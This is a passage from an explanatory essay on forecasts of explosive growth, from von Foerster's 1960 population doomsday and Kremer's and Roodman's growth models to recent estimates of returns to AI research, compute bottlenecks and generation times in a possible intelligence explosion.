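The table compares the formula with what happened. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded from United Nations estimates. Actual growth is the yearly average over the following decade or, for 2020, over the years since.

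| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in formula (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 0.9 |

For more than thirty years the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the doomsday. It fell below the prediction about a year later.

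The problem had been visible much earlier in the growth rate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, but the formula required it to keep rising. By 1980 anyone comparing growth rates could have seen that the forecast was going wrong, although the totals still looked better than expected.

The cause was the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as a country develops and birth rates follow later. Population grows especially fast in between, which is why it first ran ahead of the curve and then fell below it. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to limit births until the average family had just over two children. The world average is now close to that, mostly without any such mechanism.

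Even the original data did not fix the date as firmly as the quoted error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a doomsday around 2100 with *k* = 1.17 also fits reasonably well, so a small change in the exponent moves the date by more than seventy years.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration more fully. He started from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions. The growth rate of technology is then *gp*, where *p* is the population and *g* is research productivity per person.

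Kremer's second assumption came from Malthus. Population rises until output per person falls to the subsistence level, so better technology supports more people instead of making them richer. With a fixed amount of land, output is *Ap*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the last. Kremer thought land's share of output, 1 − α, was at most about a third. At that value, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports roughly 3 per cent more people.

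Together these assumptions make the population's growth rate equal to *gp*/(1 − α), and therefore proportional to population, which produces almost exactly von Foerster's hyperbola. Under the weaker assumption that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the curve still has a blow-up date.

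Kremer's table of world population runs from one million BC to 1990. In 10,000 BC the population was about 4 million and growing by 0.0045 per cent a year, and in 1960 it was about 3 billion and growing by 2 per cent. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another before ocean travel, such as the Americas and Australia. As he expected, those that began with more people grew faster in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world curve, though there were only a few such regions.

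Kremer did not forecast a singularity. In his extended model, population growth eventually declines because people have fewer children as their incomes gradually rise. An earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee had a similar feedback between people and technology but slightly different equations. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that Lee's equations produce a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. Feedback between people and technology therefore does not by itself imply a blow-up date.

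### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) models the same history as a few long periods of steady growth. Robin Hanson used estimates of world output over two million years, based on a series by the economist Brad De Long. Three exponential modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit the estimates well. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

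*The Great Cycle Rule* gives the economy's doubling time as roughly 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry. The shift to farming made growth 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it 67 times faster. If the next shift speeds up growth by a factor in the same range, the economy will double every three to twelve weeks. Hanson concluded, only "weakly", that a growth mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century.

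The date is much less certain than the doubling time. In June 1998 alone, Hanson published two other estimates of the date. *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested that growth would change within about fifty years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which modelled the supply and demand for investment, put fast growth about a century and a half away. The gap between the two estimates, 2048 and 2148, came entirely from the choice of method.

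Hanson's three growth modes contain only two transitions, so any pattern in them could easily be a coincidence. But his approach offers an idea about the singularity's form that smooth curves leave out. In his fit, farming substituted for hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the industrial transition smoother. By analogy, machines that replace human workers might bring a sharper change than machines that need people alongside them.

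### From population to output

After population growth slowed, forecasters could still fit accelerating curves to economic output. In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted such curves to world population, world output and long-running stock-market indices, and got a blow-up date of 2052, give or take ten years. In a passage Roodman quotes, they compared it to the critical point at which a material changes phase, and read it as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. They thought the peak in population growth around 1970 showed that the change had already begun.

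Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built the most careful model of this kind in 2020. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. Roodman let chance events alter the path itself, so that a plague or an early invention affects everything afterwards. Roughly, his model is

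growth rate of *y* = *sy*ᴮ + δ + random shocks

where *y* is world output, *s* sets the strength of the feedback and δ covers gains and losses that do not depend on the economy's size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential on average, and any value above 0 tends to produce a blow-up. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. On that estimate each doubling of output raises the feedback part of growth by about 46 per cent.

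The model's simulated histories vary widely. Of twenty that started in 10,000 BC, one exploded by 3000 BC and others had not exploded by AD 5000. Simulations that start from actual output in 2019 vary much less. Their median explosion date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side, and the probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability accounts for random shocks but not for imprecise parameter estimates, and it assumes that the model is right.

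There is good reason to doubt Roodman's model. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the figures since 1990 have all been at low percentiles. The Industrial Revolution was more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

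World output is falling further below the long-run curve. A simpler power-law curve that Roodman fitted to the same data reaches $500 trillion in 2037. On that curve, output would be about $130 trillion in 2026 and growing by more than 8 per cent a year. Actual growth has been around 3 per cent, which puts output nearer $90 trillion. This gap doesn't rule out a later explosion in growth.

Roodman took the prospect of acceleration seriously partly because ordinary economic theory readily allows it. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment raises each input to two. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. If investment rises in proportion, each input gains four units, reaching six, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold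 in the first round and ninefold in the second.

The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate, whatever the economy does. This fits the past century or so in rich countries fairly well. But because the model assumes steady progress, it is not evidence that growth will stay steady.

When Roodman added natural resources that the growing economy uses up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. During the rise, a forecaster could not have predicted from the growth curve alone whether it would end in explosion or collapse.

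### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies the idea of feedback to biological evolution as well as technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he illustrated it with a chart of major events, from early life to modern computers, taken from fifteen lists. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. When both axes are logarithmic, the events fall close to a straight line heading towards the present.

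In 2006 the physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled much of this material, criticised Kurzweil's use of it. He argued that the lists were not fully independent and that there was no objective standard for deciding which events were important enough to include. Modis had also found that an S-curve with its midpoint around 1990 fitted the milestones. If that curve is right, the rate of change has already peaked, and the gaps between milestones should now lengthen.

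People also know far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, which makes the problem worse because even an honest list of important events will be crowded towards the present. Someone who drew up such a list in 1900 would probably have found events converging on 1900. Schmidhuber raised a similar doubt about his own series of halving intervals.

Kurzweil's two famous dates came mainly from a different curve, the falling price of computing. He expected a machine to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and placed the singularity in 2045. By then, he estimated, the machine intelligence created each year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The 2045 date therefore depends on where he set the threshold. If the amount created each year doubles annually, a threshold of a million times instead of a billion moves the singularity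 about ten years earlier.

Kurzweil wrote that growth would remain mathematically finite but become so extreme that it would look like a rupture in history to people living before it. His 2029 date seemed outlandish to many people in 2005 and looks much more reasonable now. If it turns out to be right, that will support his reasoning about computers but provide very little evidence about the chart of milestones.

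### Ancient guesses and modern fits

The sharpest criticism of these forecasts concerns their data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Many of the other early figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

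The *Atlas* also defended its total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the kind of rising curve that, it said, everyone accepted. Anyone who fits a rising curve to the *Atlas* figures is therefore, to some extent, rediscovering the assumptions behind them. Agreement between sources does not help much, because similar estimates need not be correct, as De Long's notes on his output series, hosted by Equitable Growth, also point out.

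An error in one population estimate can remove the acceleration from much of the record. In Kremer's table, the population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 per cent afterwards. But historians cannot rule out that the population in the year 1 was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, in which case growth fell from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent.

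The table also contains exceptions to Kremer's rule. It shows the population growing at a higher rate in 4000 BC, when it was 7 million, than in the year 1, when it was 170 million. Series for economic output offer little independent support, because their figures before 1800 are mostly population multiplied by a subsistence income.

Garfinkel concluded that the growth rate certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued a much older trend. A one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. He also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from newer data, and he suspected that the model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

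In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the early data were very poor but argued that throwing them out removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as evidence for it. A series of separate exponentials also has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Since 1500, the period with the most reliable figures, growth has accelerated over several centuries rather than in one step.

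Both sides have a point, and they agree that growth is far faster than it was ten thousand years ago. *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the accelerating pattern, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous, and that seems fair. But a blow-up date depends on the exact shape of the curve, not just a general tendency to accelerate, and the exact shape is what the poor data leave most uncertain.

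Even a good fit would not establish the cause. The curve could continue only while more ideas raised output, more output led to more people, and more people produced more ideas. According to a summary from Open Philanthropy, this loop broke after the demographic transition began in about 1880, when greater output stopped leading to more people. Growth has been roughly constant since about 1900, as that explanation would predict. AI could restart the loop if companies can turn output into artificial researchers, but medieval population records cannot show whether they will.

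### What the dates are worth

The forecasts since 1998 seem to agree on the middle of this century, apart from Hanson's.

| Forecast | Main data | Type of curve | Date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population over two millennia | Hyperbola | 2026 | ±5.5 years |
| Hanson, 1998 | Output over two million years | Successive exponentials | By about 2100 | None |
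| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population, output and share prices | Accelerating curve with blow-up | 2052 | ±10 years |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Price of computing | Exponential or faster | 2045 | None |
| Roodman, 2020 | Output since 10,000 BC | Accelerating curve with random shocks | 2047 | ±16 years |

This agreement is weaker than it appears. Johansen and Sornette used De Long's series, as Hanson did, and Roodman's early figures are based on similar population estimates. Kurzweil used different data, but his date refers to a different event.

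The mathematics of these curves also tends to put the blow-up within a lifetime. In the simple case, the time remaining equals 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. With Roodman's *B* of 0.55 and growth of 3 per cent a year, that is about 61 years. If growth is still 3 per cent next year, the answer will still be 61 years. The time remaining shrinks only if growth speeds up, so the growth rate is more informative than the date.

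Uncertainty about when a blow-up will happen shrinks as the date gets closer, but only roughly in proportion to the time remaining. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then left. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves a similar result for a random model of accelerating growth. Even for an observer who knows all the model's constants, uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks as a fraction of that time.

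On form, the curves give some reason to reject the assumption that growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is permanent. They also show how quickly a transition could happen if the feedback resumed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that growth might follow a hyperbola only briefly and still cover a huge range before levelling off. But the curves cannot show what will happen when the old pattern fails. The population curve ended in a slowdown, and Roodman's simulation with natural resources ended in a crash.

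### Nordhaus's tests

Researchers can avoid relying on ancient data by looking for the start of explosive growth in current statistics. Nordhaus (2015) proposed tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defined the singularity as a boundary after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, the outcome depends mainly on whether information technology can substitute for other inputs. If it can, ever cheaper computing can accelerate growth across the economy; otherwise, the inputs that improve slowly will limit growth.

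Each test compares the economy with what the model predicts as a singularity approaches. For example, productivity growth should rise, and capital should take a growing share of income as machines replace workers. In the 2015 version, only two of seven indicators matched the predictions, as Futurism reported, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He kept that conclusion in the published version, Nordhaus (2021). The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* interprets this conclusion as meaning not before 2100.

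The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. Of the six indicators it lists from the 2021 paper, it keeps productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. It drops two because they are hard to measure, and it also drops the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected that ratio to rise, but the lab thinks it might fall because each machine would eventually produce so much more, so the direction of a warning sign can depend on the theory behind it.

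The lab follows twelve series, including its own additions. For each, it fits a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what would have happened if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. The lab counts a recent value as mild evidence of takeoff if it is higher than in 80 per cent of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is higher than in 95 per cent.

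In mid-2026, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets showed strong evidence of takeoff. Electricity generation and two other measures of investment in computing showed mild evidence. Seven series were neutral, including output, productivity and real interest rates. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

Chance alone would put two or three of twelve series above the 80 per cent line, so five is slightly suggestive, but several of the series measure nearly the same thing. Both strong results also continue trends that began long before modern AI, and they count because the method compares them with a flat line from 2010.

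The neutral reading on interest rates is interesting because rates reflect expectations as well as present conditions. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates before a boom arrives. Most of the other measures respond only after AI has changed production across the economy.

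## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Growth curves and national statistics show little about how AI would speed up AI research, so some researchers model that feedback loop directly. Ray Solomonoff published the oldest such model in 1985, and Hutter later borrowed it. In this model, once AI systems take over the research, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last (two years, one year, half a year and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

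The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed how little acceleration this result needs, as Ord recounts. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce its successor. If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, it needs 2/*n* years, and the total time grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 15 years after a thousand generations. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, the generations take 2 years, ½ year, 2/9 year and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 3.3 years. Speed therefore has to grow only slightly faster than linearly, not exponentially, to produce a blow-up date.

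Neither model accounts for research getting harder. Keeping Moore's law going has taken ever more researchers and money. A new kind of chip also takes years to reach production, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Recent modelling therefore mostly concerns whether better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, could drive an intelligence explosion.

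### The meaning of r

These models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

rate of progress in *A* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add. At 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ/*A*^β. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises.

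Once AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate then varies as *A*^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare λ and β by their ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* equals 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. In Sandberg's growth equation, φ is 1 + λ − β, so any *r* above 1 gives a blow-up date.

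Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good, which supplies four times as many automated researchers, more than enough to double the effort again. If *r* is ½, doubling the effort yields only 1.4 times as many, which is too few for the next doubling, so the feedback loop slows.

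This makes *r* the closest equivalent in AI research to *k* in Szilard's chain reaction. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar "reproduction number", which compares what AI adds to research with how fast the remaining problems get harder. In this model, self-amplifying progress starts when the number crosses a threshold, whatever the system's level of intelligence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improve. Good had thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

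### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI. They compared the number of papers in each field, as a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

The table compares two of these with an earlier estimate for chess programs and one from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli measured efficiency mainly by how much computing power a finished system needs to reach a fixed score, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can run.

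| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Efficiency of finished systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. For reinforcement learning, the third field that Ho and Whitfill studied, the range is 0.38 to 2.71. These ranges make an explosion plausible, but they are too wide to establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

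The ranges also don't account for problems with the data. Counting papers about language misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. If those fields grew more slowly than language research, the true *r* is higher than the estimate. But companies were buying far more computing power over the same years, and some software improvements help mainly on large computers. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* could be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

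A second estimate by Ho and Whitfill shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of data. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. If computing counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold, compared with 1.89 in the earlier estimate for the same field.

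### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if *r* stayed near its central estimates and nothing else slowed it. The averages for the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the growth rate varies as *A*^0.39. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

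| Doubling | Length in months | Total months so far | Speed of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

A tenfold speed-up takes about eight and a half doublings. Rounding up to nine gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. A year's progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. In the model, the infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total. Some factor missing from the equation would therefore have to slow progress soon afterwards.

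The result is very sensitive to *r*. With Tadepalli's 1.07 and the same β, a tenfold speed-up takes about seven years and 47 doublings of software efficiency, or about 14 orders of magnitude. That may be impossible, because Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that software has only between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude left to gain after full automation. An *r* slightly above 1 might therefore never produce a noticeable explosion.

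The same *r* can give different speeds. λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's model, because researchers get in one another's way, but the average here is 1.40. Setting λ to 1 and lowering β to keep *r* unchanged lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

The calculation may also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when automated researchers first arrive. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would provide 20 million researcher-days of work each day, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. It is unclear whether 20 million automated researchers could find enough useful work.

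### The case against an explosion

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave several reasons to think runaway growth improbable. He argued, for instance, that people who predict a singularity confuse being good at a task with being good at improving one's ability to do it. He noted that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the learning algorithms themselves, which people still had to refine with great effort.

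That was a fair description of 2016. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. The distinction still matters because writing code is only part of research, but it no longer separates two kinds of system.

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns has held up better. If an AI system improves itself forever but each improvement is half the size of the last, it can go from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, but it never reaches 2. This assumption is harsher than the one in Jones's equation, where any positive β makes ideas harder to find but never exhausts them, so the equation cannot produce such a ceiling. The estimates of *r* measure how quickly returns have diminished so far and can't rule out a ceiling later.

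Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time however many researchers there are.

### The computing bottleneck

Of the possible frictions, experts disagree most about computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas for AI software. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if computing accounts for two-thirds of research input and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only 26 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/3)). This divides *r* by three, which lowers even the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. The objection is serious because the same researchers supplied the estimates that make an explosion look likely.

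The calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is true using data on AI companies. They got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In the first, researchers' work substitutes well for computing power, so an intelligence explosion could happen. In the second, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and researchers' work hardly substitutes for computing power at all, so extra researchers would mostly have to wait for chips.

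One reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and suggests that this could continue to speed them up. But the reply fails if an experiment must always be a fixed fraction of the size of the best training run, say a hundredth. More efficient software makes the best run more powerful, so experiments must become more powerful too, and the company can still run only as many as before.

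The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers can sometimes make such predictions already by extrapolating from very small training runs, and automated researchers might get better at it. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. But an experiment at the largest scale would cost as much as a leading company's training run, so few organisations could carry it out.

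A bottleneck can also allow a large acceleration before it limits progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a standard economic formula in which ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace another. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take twelve days. If the formula gives equal weight to computing and labour, the limit is 2^(1/0.2), or 32. It falls to 2 if ρ is −1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, and values in this range imply anything from a modest speed-up to an upheaval.

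Data could also be a bottleneck, because the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now reduce their need for such text by making many attempts and learning from the ones that pass a check. AI research has plenty of these checks, but biology has fewer because a system has to wait for results from the physical world.

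### Tasks that resist automation

In Jones's equation, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Walsh had made a similar point using Vinge's example of a dog, which would not learn chess by thinking faster.

Tadepalli splits progress into efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing produces on automated tasks, and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Without gains in capability, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Gains in capability alone aren't enough either, because the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

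He measured capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. He combined its growth with data on how long research tasks take people. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that AI cannot yet do. If people still do half the work, one doubling reduces their share to 20 per cent, and the next to 8 per cent.

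An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Better measurements of the rate of efficiency progress would narrow the uncertainty more than better measurements of everything else in the model combined. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't address the computing objection.

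Uneven automation could also produce a short burst of growth that looks like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the computing power, making one of them a thousand times as efficient only about doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress accelerates at first and then stalls. They think such growth spurts are likely, especially in work where AI can easily check its own results.

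These models also allow for a narrow explosion, in which AI systems might rapidly improve at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at the rest of the economy's work. An observer inside an AI company and one studying national output could then both have accurate data and still disagree about whether a singularity was happening.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that figure has been rising. The estimate is rough, and a better one would need AI companies' own data on automation. It also leaves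 out a slower loop, in which these companies spend their growing revenue on more chips, easing the computing bottleneck.

### Why generation time matters

The last of the four frictions, slow steps in research, affects the shape of an explosion as well as its speed. A large training run can take three months or more. Jones's equation leaves out such delays, so each improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next one. Ord examined what happens when each cycle of the feedback loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time.

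Suppose each generation of AI increases capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth. But if every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any period, so capability remains finite at every date, however large the gains. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability reaches infinity after a single generation time.

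Ord proves that a blow-up date has two requirements. Generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, as they do in Solomonoff's model, and capability must grow without limit. Adding just one unit of capability per generation meets the second requirement, but if generation times don't shrink fast enough, even multiplying capability by an astronomical factor each generation won't produce a blow-up. Walsh's system fails the second requirement because it never reaches 2.

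*The Singularity Has a Distribution* reaches the same conclusion from a different equation. If *r* is the average of Chan and colleagues' central estimates, and there is a fixed three-month delay between making an improvement and using it, there is no blow-up, but the number of digits needed to write down the capability level eventually doubles about every six months.

In most continuous models, growth of this kind is a rare case between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil still preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In models with delays, it is the normal form of super-exponential growth. Some generation times might fall a lot, but probably none can approach zero. Replacing the most advanced chipmaking equipment takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software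 tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would soon run out.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects that an explosion would change shape as it went on. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at the familiar rate. As AI takes over, research moves from human speed towards machine speed, so the generation time shrinks and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time can shrink no further, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential if each generation still improves capability by the same percentage. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

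A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the second phase could predict that phase well and still be badly wrong about the third. The height of the ceiling is also uncertain. The limits of intelligence itself might set it, but silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might set a much lower one, so two explosions could follow the same curve for a year and end at very different levels.

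Nobody can tell from measurements over a finite period whether growth is heading for a blow-up date without making strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. The answer depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of capability that no system has reached. Two feedback rules could agree up to a thousand times today's capability, after which one levels off and the other blows up. If growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months keep rising by ten percentage points a month, there is no blow-up date, though those first three months might look like the start of a hyperbola.

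Ord thinks measuring the returns to research still provides useful but limited evidence. He suggests also tracking how those returns are changing and how far generation times could fall, and says governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. A company's training schedule is easier to observe than its returns to research.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on how capability is measured. In chess, the ratings of the best programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. A logarithmic scale can make super-exponential growth look ordinary, but it cannot remove a blow-up date, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite.

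Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100 per cent. Ord warns that the time horizon behaves similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it goes.

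Change could be drastic even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How uncertain the date would remain

Even a forecaster who knew the right equation would not know the exact date, because discoveries come at irregular intervals. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* replaces the smooth progress in Chan and colleagues' model with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor and makes the next one likely to come sooner. The table gives the time from full automation to the blow-up date, using Chan and colleagues' average values of λ and β and the same starting pace.

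| Size of each improvement | Average wait in months | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 |

The date of a singularity is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small steps, because the luck averages out, but with a few large breakthroughs much depends on when the next one arrives. Nobody knows which description fits AI research better.

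Waiting for more evidence shortens the range of likely dates, but not as a proportion of the time left, because after each improvement the process starts again exactly as before, only faster. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left until the blow-up is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. When the next doubling is 4.5 months away on average, the range is about 10 to 32 months. When it is a week away, the range is about two to seven weeks.

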